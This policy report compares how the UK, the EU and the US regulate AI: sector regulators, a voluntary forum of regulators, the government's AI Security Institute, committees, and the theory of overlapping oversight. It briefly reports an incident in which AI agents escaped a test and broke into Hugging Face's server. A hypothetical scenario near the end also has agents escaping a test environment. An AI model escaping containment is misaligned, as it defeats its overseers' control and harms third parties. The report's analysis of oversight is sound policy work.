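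The plan has not become law as quickly as the AI omnibus. In May 2026 the national governments were still revising the wider package. The *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text* (2026) lists the package's aims as cutting compliance costs for businesses and administrative costs for the authorities that supervise them.

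## AI in the United Kingdom: existing regulators and a forum that links them

Since 2023 Britain has left AI to the regulators that already oversee each industry, much as the United States did with biotechnology products. It has no general AI law and no regulator for AI models. British regulators do not enforce the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed after Britain left the European Union. Four regulators coordinate some of their work on AI through a voluntary forum, and a government institute tests the most advanced models when their makers agree. In July 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced one.

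### Five principles and no new law

Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, introduced the policy in a white paper in March 2023. She called AI a general-purpose technology in her *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*. Because its uses differ, the government thought a regulator who knows banking should judge AI in banks, and one who knows medicine should judge it in hospitals.

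The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* gives regulators five principles to apply. AI should be safe and secure, companies should be open about how they use it, it should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for it, and people should be able to challenge harmful decisions. Regulators apply the principles through guidance, using powers they already have. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against a lender whose software treats customers unfairly because FCA rules already require fair treatment. The fairness principle does not give a regulator power over hiring software if it has none already.

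According to the law firm Wiggin, the government said it might later require regulators by law to consider the principles, "when parliamentary time allows". It never imposed this duty, which would have bound regulators rather than AI companies. The main argument for waiting was that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation", which Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) identifies as the neatest summary of the policy.

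Separate regulators might miss risks that crossed their boundaries, so the government planned a central team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The team would track such risks, check how regulators applied the principles, and look for gaps. It could advise independent regulators but not direct them.

In DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a February 2024 response to comments on the white paper, ministers promised regulators £10 million to build their expertise. They also conceded that general-purpose models were a problem for the policy, because companies in every sector may use the same model and the law may hold them responsible for harm that only the model's maker could have prevented. Ministers made a case for binding duties on the makers of the most capable models but wanted to understand the risks better before legislating.

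### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Three regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, before the AI policy existed, because their work on large technology companies increasingly overlapped. The FCA became the fourth member in 2021.

| Member | What it oversees | A question it might ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | Do a few companies control the models that others need? |
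| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial firms' treatment of customers | Does a bank's chatbot mislead people about loans? |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data | Did a developer train its model on people's data lawfully? |
| Ofcom | Telecoms, broadcasting and online safety | Do social networks remove illegal AI-made images? |

The forum's members publish a joint work plan each year, share research and specialists, and try to keep their guidance consistent. The forum itself cannot make rules, fine companies or settle disputes between its members, and each member must still follow its own statutes.

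Cooperation can still help, as it did with Google's plan to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. Advertisers use these cookies to follow people from one website to another. Blocking them might protect privacy, which concerned the ICO, but might also strengthen Google against rival advertising firms, which concerned the CMA. The two regulators had published a joint statement on competition and data protection in May 2021, listed among the DRCF's *Press Releases*, and they examined Google's plan together. In February 2022 the CMA accepted binding commitments from Google, using powers it had under competition law rather than any granted by the forum.

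In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended establishing the forum in statute and giving it the power to direct its members, but the government left it voluntary. The forum also leaves out the regulators of much of the economy. If a bank and a hospital use the same chatbot, the forum includes the regulator that would examine the bank's use but not the one that oversees medical devices. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is not a member either.

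### A joint advice service for firms

On 22 April 2024 the forum launched a year-long trial of a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. A company developing an app that reads customers' bank transactions and suggests how to save money, for example, would need to know whether the ICO will accept its use of the data and whether the FCA will treat its suggestions as financial advice. Normally it would have to ask each regulator separately, but the Hub let it submit one application and receive one free answer agreed by the relevant regulators. The advice was informal and did not exempt the company from any rule. The forum also published anonymised cases so that other firms could learn from them.

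Whittaker reports in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI* that the Hub received 30 applications. It gave nine organisations a full response and partly helped 11, leaving ten with neither. It also published eight case studies.

Thirty applications in a year is few for a country with thousands of AI companies. Firms may not have heard of the service, may have preferred the advice that the FCA and the ICO already offered separately, or may have been reluctant to describe an unfinished product to several regulators at once. The figures don't show which explanation is right. The forum published its lessons from the trial in October 2025, and DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) describes them as informing the next phase of its work.

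The Hub helped companies understand existing rules and could spare them some duplicated effort. It was not designed to close gaps in regulation, and it could not create a rule for a product that no regulator covered.

### A tester without the power to order changes

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. They test advanced models, often before release, for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. If they find a danger, they can tell the company and the government but cannot order the company to fix the model or delay its release.

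*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that under a voluntary arrangement a company may refuse early access to a model, keep an incident to itself, or go ahead when its own safety assessment is more favourable than AISI's.

In May 2024 another Commons committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite agreeing to, Computer Weekly reported. AISI's access to models seems to have improved since. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that it already received recent leading models before release from companies including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

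AISI's lack of legal power may have made this cooperation easier, and the same may be true of CISA in the United States. AISI also has influence through its advice. On 29 November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day and called for international action, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026). But he could only ask AI companies to be open with the institute.

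### What regulators and committees found

In early 2024 the main regulators told the Commons science committee that they were "well-placed to respond" to AI in their own sectors, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Their resources varied widely. Ofcom had about 60 AI specialists, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission reported that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016, a large cut after inflation.

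The House of Commons committee agreed that Britain should work through existing regulators, but its report on the governance of AI (House of Commons, 2024) called the £10 million clearly insufficient compared with the money available to AI developers. The committee welcomed the government's plan to check whether regulators needed new powers, and asked for quarterly reports on how well the policy was working. A regulator's confidence in its own sector is also little evidence of how well the system covers activities that belong to no sector, or models that serve all of them.

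The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, had raised this problem in July 2023. Its report, quoted in Futurum Group's *UK AI Regulations Criticized*, described Britain's approach as resting on a "diffuse network of regulators and laws". Coverage was thin in areas such as hiring, where no single regulator oversees employers as the FCA oversees banks. A rejected applicant may have a claim under discrimination or data protection law, but first has to find out that software played a part in the decision.

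Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, after taking evidence for more than a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calls the law "patchy and confused" and finds that no single body coordinates AI regulation, although the 2023 policy had planned a central team to look for gaps. The committee also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to their customers, who are often smaller and less able to find a fault in the model.

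Financial regulators could gain direct oversight of a company that makes AI models. A 2023 law lets the Treasury name outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, which brings them under the regulators' oversight. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet named any. The power concerns financial stability, so it would not help a hospital that uses the same supplier.

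No sector regulator can require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities and show that it is safe enough before release. A company must get approval for some products that contain a model, such as many medical devices, but the approval covers the product. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), UK law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it. A duty that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. *Guardrails for growth* therefore also calls for controls on training and on companies' internal use of their models.

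### Committees that cannot block a bill

British committees overlap as American ones do. The human rights committee justified its inquiry on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology and the committee's remit extends across all subjects. In a letter of 4 September titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. In October the business committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, questioned AI companies, former employees and officials about much the same issue.

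This overlap matters less than it would in Congress. These select committees investigate and recommend, while the House of Commons normally sets up a separate committee to examine each government bill. The government also decides how the Commons uses most of its time. A rival committee chair therefore could not have stopped an AI bill, and the lack of such a bill is mainly the government's choice.

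Members can introduce bills without the government's support, but these rarely become law. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced a bill to create an AI authority that would check whether existing regulators were covering AI and look for gaps between them. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed later that month when Parliament dissolved for the general election.

### The promised bill in late 2026

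In July 2024, the new Labour government promised in the King's Speech to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Ministers then put off consulting on the bill. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the human rights committee that ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", so it might not have covered systems such as ChatGPT.

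The government has legislated on narrower problems. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to bring chatbots that had escaped regulation under rules on illegal content. In October the government also added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly sets security duties for essential services. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it in that form, AI companies could no longer simply refuse a test. But as described, officials would have to choose to use the power, and developers would have no general duty to prove a model safe first.

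According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government had two months to answer the human rights committee, and the deadline passed without any commitments. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It could settle disputes between ministers but could not direct independent regulators. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also sets out plans for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, under which developers would report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. Burnham did not announce an AI bill, and two days later *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the agreement would come before any dedicated legislation.

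### Flexibility or a statute

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended the government's decision to wait by telling the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that it was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). The danger is plausible, since most leading developers are American or Chinese and could release a model in Britain late or not at all. The EU's rules have not driven the main developers out of Europe, but the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so developers have more reason to stay.

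Lord Harper, who served in the government that wrote the white paper, defended the policy in the Lords in June. He said existing regulators should apply the principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation, and he opposed a single AI regulator (Hansard, 2026). Regulators can also revise guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute.

Narayan (2026) argued in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that laws achieve little without expert institutions to carry them out. His example was Britain's early factory laws, which did little to protect children until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. But the example also supports the critics, because the inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent and AISI has no such right.

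Critics of the voluntary system want to add legal powers to this expertise. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. Holmes objects to the government's separate measures on chatbots, copyright and advanced models. He argues in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) that AI already affects scam victims, benefit claimants and job seekers, and that a law on advanced models alone might not help them.

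They disagree about what the new body should do. The human rights committee wants a single regulator for all AI, with power to set codes of practice and punish companies. The committee would also require advance approval for high-risk uses and prohibit very powerful systems that could escape human control. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead turn AISI into the regulator for the most advanced models. That would give legal powers to people who already know how to test models, but developers that now show AISI unfinished models might share less with it if it could fine them.

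## Comparing the arrangements

Governments have tried at least six arrangements for technologies and problems that cut across subjects. The table compares each with the usual approach, in which existing committees and agencies handle whatever falls within their own subject, as American agencies do with biotechnology. Any of these arrangements can still fail because of gaps, duplicated work, conflicting rules or decisions that nobody makes.

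| Arrangement | Who could decide | Failures it reduced | Failures it made worse or left alone | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One committee with one agency (US atomic energy) | The Joint Committee and the Commission | Duplication, conflicting rules, no decision | Gaps, such as warm water from reactors | Congress split the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977 |
| Select committee without bill-writing power (US House, climate) | The standing committees, as before | None directly | No decision | Republicans let it lapse after the 2010 election; Democrats ran another from 2019 to 2023 |
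| Lead agency (US cybersecurity, by industry) | The lead agency, within its existing powers | Some duplication, because each industry has a main contact | Gaps where the lead agency lacks firm authority, as with water | Still in force |
| Coordinator (US climate office, National Cyber Director) | The agencies, under pressure from the president | Conflicting rules and duplication, for cars | Gaps; duplication in cybersecurity | The climate office closed in 2011; the cyber director remains |
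| Forum of equals (UK digital regulators) | Each regulator separately | Some conflicting rules and duplication | Gaps, especially outside its four members | Still running |
| Split between models and uses (EU AI Act) | The AI Office for models, mostly national authorities for uses | The gap over models | Duplication with older laws; possible delay when a fault involves both | The AI Office began enforcing the rules for models in August 2026 |

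Only the Atomic Energy Commission and the EU's AI Office gained new legal power over the companies they oversaw. Select committees, coordinators and forums did not, so they could not close a gap caused by a lack of legal authority.

The table is weak evidence about what would happen elsewhere. Most rows rest on one or two cases, and the EU's row describes the system's design more than its results. Governments also choose arrangements that suit their politics. For example, regulators who already get on are more likely to set up a forum, so a forum may work well more because of its members than because of its structure.

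### Similar arrangements with different results

Coordinators had the most varied record. President Obama's climate office had no statutory basis but helped two agencies write joint standards for cars. The National Cyber Director, whose office was created by statute, has made limited progress in aligning cybersecurity rules. The climate office had the easier task because the two agencies measured nearly the same thing and the industry wanted a single standard. The cyber director has to deal with 37 agencies, some of them independent of the president, that want different information for different reasons.

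A statute matters more for who controls the coordination. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, collected the laws on agencies working together and found that most make it mandatory and put an agency that Congress favours in charge. Such laws can limit a president's political influence over how agencies carry out a policy, but Shah warns that they can also make it less clear who in the executive branch is accountable.

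Powerful committees have differed just as much in how readily they act. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy acted quickly, helped by secrecy and by a Congress whose two chambers were always controlled by the same party. The 2011 joint committee on the deficit, with equal numbers from each party, reached no agreement. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a climate bill only after its chairman changed. A single strong committee can therefore speed up a decision its members want or block one they don't.

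Industry support explains some results that committee structure cannot. Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity bill in 2012 but passed one in 2015, after industry support had changed and while the committees were much the same.

After a crisis, officials mostly used powers they already had. Those powers were enough to impose compulsory pipeline rules after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, and for California to sue after the break-in at Hugging Face. But by early December 2026, Congress had not given any federal official the power to stop the next dangerous test.

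### What federal executives reported

Most of these cases concern whether a bill passed or a rule took effect, so they show less about how the number of committees affects an agency's ordinary work. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) studied this in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* by sending a survey to 6,690 federal executives and programme managers during the Congress of 2007 to 2009. A third replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus, and nearly 2,000 finished the survey.

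The survey asked respondents how much influence various groups had over policy decisions in their agency, on a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("a great deal"). It also asked how many congressional committees actively oversaw the agency, and the most common answer was three or four. The researchers subtracted each respondent's score for congressional committees from their score for the White House, so a higher number meant the respondent rated the White House as more influential relative to the committees.

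The White House's advantage over Congress in influence grew with the number of committees. When the average answer in an agency rose one step, for example from "1–2" committees to "3–4", the advantage rose by 0.22, or nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was comparable to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the White House's stayed at "a good bit". The pattern was weaker among executives in the same agency, at 0.07 to 0.09 per step.

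*The Irony of Congressional Oversight* (2014), a summary Selin wrote for CSDI, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, gives two possible reasons why a president may have more influence than Congress over an agency that several committees oversee. The president can direct the agency alone, while the committees need time and staff to agree on a response, even if they want the same thing. The committees may also want different things, so that the agency receives no clear instruction.

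To tell these explanations apart, Clinton and colleagues looked at 30 agencies for which they could identify the committees involved and estimate their political positions from members' votes. In 25 of them, at least one committee was to the left of the agency's career staff and another was to the right, so almost any change in the agency's policy would have displeased at least one committee. When the analysis included both the number of committees and the distance between them, only the number seemed to matter. They call this result speculative because nearly every agency had committees that were both numerous and divided.

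They also checked whether the causation ran the other way, with more committees getting involved because the White House was already gaining influence over an agency, and found little evidence that it did.

The survey also records only what executives believed during one Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican president was in his second term. It did not measure whether agencies overseen by fewer committees did better work. Still, it suggests that overlapping jurisdiction weakens Congress after a law has passed as well as before. At least 15 committees can claim part of AI policy, and presidents have set much of that policy by order.

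Executives in independent commissions, such as the FTC, reported far more congressional influence than executives in other agencies did. The legal form of an AI regulator might therefore affect Congress's influence as much as the number of committees does.

### Whether oversight improves an agency's work

Congress could have a lot of influence over an agency without improving its performance. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) tests this possibility on improper payments, a problem where members of both parties want the same result. Agencies make improper payments when they pay the wrong person or amount, or pay without the required checks. These payments totaled $247 billion in fiscal year 2022.

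Ban and Hill used figures from 2000 to 2021 to compare agencies whose officials had testified at hearings on improper payments with agencies whose officials had not. In each year after a hearing, the share of an agency's payments that were improper fell by about 0.1 percentage points. For individual programmes the fall was about 0.17 points. These effects are small compared with the average rate of 5.9 percent in 2021. The main federal highway programme made $697 million in improper payments that year, and a cut of 0.2 points would have reduced that to about $598 million.

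The result also depends on the method. Rates appeared about 1.5 points lower, on average, in the years after a hearing under one alternative calculation, but another, meant to remove a known bias in such comparisons, showed no substantial effect. The rate seemed to rise in the year of the hearing itself, probably because officials started looking harder for errors.

This was a favourable test for Congress because everyone agreed on the goal and could measure it in dollars. Members agree much less about AI, and no one has a similar measure of how well an agency oversees it. A new AI committee could hold many useful hearings without changing much inside the agencies.

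### Why agencies cooperate without orders

Agencies often cooperate without instructions from Congress, and sharing expertise is not their only reason. Political scientists compared pairs of agencies that wrote rules together between 1997 and 2012 with pairs that did not. Agencies were most likely to write joint rules when they agreed with each other but disagreed with the president. About 30 percent of such pairs wrote a joint rule during a presidential term, compared with about 21 percent of pairs whose views were closer to the president's.

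One explanation is that a joint rule is harder for the White House to dismiss, because agreement between two agencies suggests that the policy is sound, and they can share the blame if it is unpopular. The White House office that reviews rules asked for changes to joint rules less often than to other rules, by 13.5 percentage points. However, the researchers could not check every rule for a legal duty to work together, so some of the cooperation may have been compulsory. The joint car standards don't fit the explanation well either, since Obama wanted them.

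Pairs of agencies wrote joint rules only when at least one major law gave both of them a role. Cooperation was also easier between agencies with similar politics. A voluntary forum of AI regulators may therefore be least useful when two of its members disagree strongly.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau began a 1969 article on duplication in government by describing an emergency landing. His plane's rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot could steer by other means, and Landau thought that government offices needed backups too. Reformers usually try to give each task to exactly one office, which leaves nobody in a position to notice that office's mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces a passage in which Landau wrote that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect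 error.

Landau also argued that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" produce "geometric increases in reliability", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). Suppose a government institute tests AI models and misses 20 of every 100 dangerous faults. A university laboratory that tests the same models separately and just as carefully will catch 16 of those 20, leaving 4. A third equally careful tester would leave fewer than one on average.

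This arithmetic assumes that the testers' mistakes are unrelated. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, notes that engineers make the same assumption when they give an aircraft several engines. But if the institute and the laboratory both rely on the company's documents, and 10 of the 100 faults cannot be found with those documents, both will miss those 10. Each may still miss only 20 faults in all, but about 11 faults will get past both testers instead of 4. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission withheld worrying test results from the Joint Committee, which could not act as a backup without them.

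Differences between overseers therefore matter as much as their number. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore (2012) distinguish identical units from different units that do the same job. An example of the second kind is American nuclear weapons, which the military can launch from bombers, submarines or the ground. An institute that attacks a model to find its weaknesses and a regulator that studies patients' complaints are more likely to catch each other's mistakes than two offices that send the company the same questionnaire.

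Agencies also differ from engines in that they can choose how hard to work. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a political superior, such as Congress, decides how many agencies should do a task, and the agencies choose their policies or their effort. When the agencies' goals differ from the superior's, overlap can help because the superior need not depend on a single agency that disagrees with it. Overlap helps less if even one agency shares the superior's goals, and it may be unnecessary if the superior can take the task away from an agency.

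But several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others. If the institute and the laboratory each relax and miss 50 percent of the faults, together they miss 25 percent, while one careful tester would miss 20 percent. The pair does better only if each misses less than about 45 percent.

Overlap creates another problem when each overseer can block a product. If the institute and the laboratory each independently reject 10 percent of safe models by mistake, and a model needs approval from both, they will together block 19 percent of safe models. A second tester who can only warn would avoid this, though the company might ignore the warning.

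Duplication also raises costs for companies. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, linked redundancy among government bodies to contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships. In the United States, GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) made 97 new suggestions to Congress and the agencies, as part of an effort that GAO thinks could bring benefits of $100 billion or more.

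Doran argues that Congress creates most overlapping programmes by accident. Each committee protects its jurisdiction by setting up its own programmes, which is one reason the government had 82 programmes to improve teacher quality in 2011. Accidental overlap is unlikely to provide the independent checks that Landau wanted. Doran would let committees keep developing rival proposals but weaken the powers that help each get its own version into law. Under this approach, Congress would compare the rival AI testing bodies that members have already proposed and then fund one.

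### One incident under six arrangements

Suppose one company's AI model causes three problems in the same month. A hospital chatbot that uses the model tells a patient on blood thinners that a large dose of aspirin is safe. A criminal uses the model to write messages that pretend to be from a bank's fraud department, and empties a pensioner's account. Agents running on an unreleased version of the model escape from a test environment and enter another company's server.

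All three problems arose because the company had changed the model's training to reward finishing tasks and penalise refusing or asking questions. Someone who saw only the problem with the patient, the pensioner or the server would probably treat it as an isolated fault.

An AI commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission would have the best chance of finding the cause, because all three reports would go to it. It could also order the company to undo the change. But its staff might know little about hospitals, and if it also had the job of promoting AI, it might prefer not to disclose the connection. A single congressional committee could write a new law quickly, but doctors who thought the law too weak would have no other committee to ask for a stronger one.

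A select committee without bill-writing power would do nothing in the first week, when existing agencies and the police would have to respond. Later it could question the company, the hospital and the bank at one hearing, which might reveal the common cause. Any bill would still have to go through the health, banking and science committees, among others.

A lead agency for AI could collect what the health department, the bank's supervisor and the company knew. Its statute would determine whether it could order a change to the model. If Congress instead copied the cybersecurity arrangement and named a lead agency for each industry, the health department would investigate the patient's case and the Treasury would investigate the fraud. Officials might then never compare the two cases or connect them to the escape.

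A White House coordinator could have the agencies send the company a single set of questions, which would save time while the company's engineers were still looking for the cause. But if no agency had authority over tests before release, the coordinator would have nobody to send to the laboratory.

Under the British system, the financial and data protection regulators could discuss the fraud through their forum. The medical regulator does not belong to it, so the patient's case might not come up. The AI Security Institute could find the effect of the training change if the company let it examine the model.

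In the EU, a national regulator could take the chatbot off the market if it counted as a medical device. The police would look for the criminal, and the AI Office could demand documents from the company and require it to change the model. The AI Office would see the connection only if the medical regulator and the police passed on what they knew, or if the company worked it out and reported it. Its power over the escape is uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models.

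### Which tasks suit one body

None of the six arrangements handles every part of this incident well, partly because the parts call for different skills. Camacho and Glicksman argue in *Functional Government in 3-D* (2013) that two agencies with authority over the same subject do not duplicate each other if they perform different functions, such as monitoring and enforcement. Merging agencies may not remove duplication. In 2012 President Obama proposed combining six business and trade agencies to reduce overlap, but Camacho and Glicksman point out that the new department's four divisions would still have seemed to overlap.

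Testing models is a good candidate for a single body. The same model may be used in a bank, a hospital and a school, and their regulators don't each need to test its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Few people have the skills to do this, and a hospital regulator would struggle to hire them. Having a single tester also means that fewer officials hold dangerous results, such as a working method of attack. However, missing a severe danger could do so much harm that there is a case for paying a separate team to retest some models by different methods, and for publishing how often it finds something new. This would provide the kind of backup Landau argues for, while making it harder for either team to become careless.

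Incident reports should also go to a single recipient, because only someone who received all the reports on the patient, the fraud and the escape could easily notice that they were connected. The company would complete one form and meet one deadline. The recipient would have to pass the reports on quickly, as CISA must with reports of cyberattacks. Otherwise the medical regulator might hear about a dangerous chatbot too late.

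Sector regulators are better placed than a body that tests models to decide what counts as harm in their own field and how to respond. A health regulator's medical staff know how much aspirin is dangerous and whether nurses would have caught the mistake. Bank supervisors know what a bank should have done before it released a pensioner's savings. Sector regulators can also act against the hospital and the bank, which the testing body may have no authority to do.

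The most serious objection to this division is that regulators cannot always separate a fault in a model from a fault in its use. Suppose the chatbot's answer about aspirin had been correct for most adults. The testers, looking only at the model, might find nothing wrong. The medical regulator might find that the hospital had followed the model maker's instructions, which never said that the chatbot needed a list of the patient's medicines. Each could reasonably conclude that the other was responsible, and the division itself would leave the patient's injury unaddressed. Ting's problem could also return if each body checked less carefully because it assumed that the other was checking.

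A duty to investigate together would help. In the EU's limited version, the AI Office must share relevant information about a model with a national regulator that asks, but it does not have to run a new test. Giving sector regulators the right to order tests, or placing medical staff in the testing body, would deal with more of the problem, but it would require more staff and slow all other work.

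Some critics of Britain's system want one regulator for all AI, to avoid the boundary between agencies. But Freeman and Rossi's doubts about mergers apply here too, because the single regulator's medical and testing departments could still disagree about who was responsible for the aspirin. Their common head could settle the matter faster than two agencies could, though outsiders would find it harder to learn what each department had argued.
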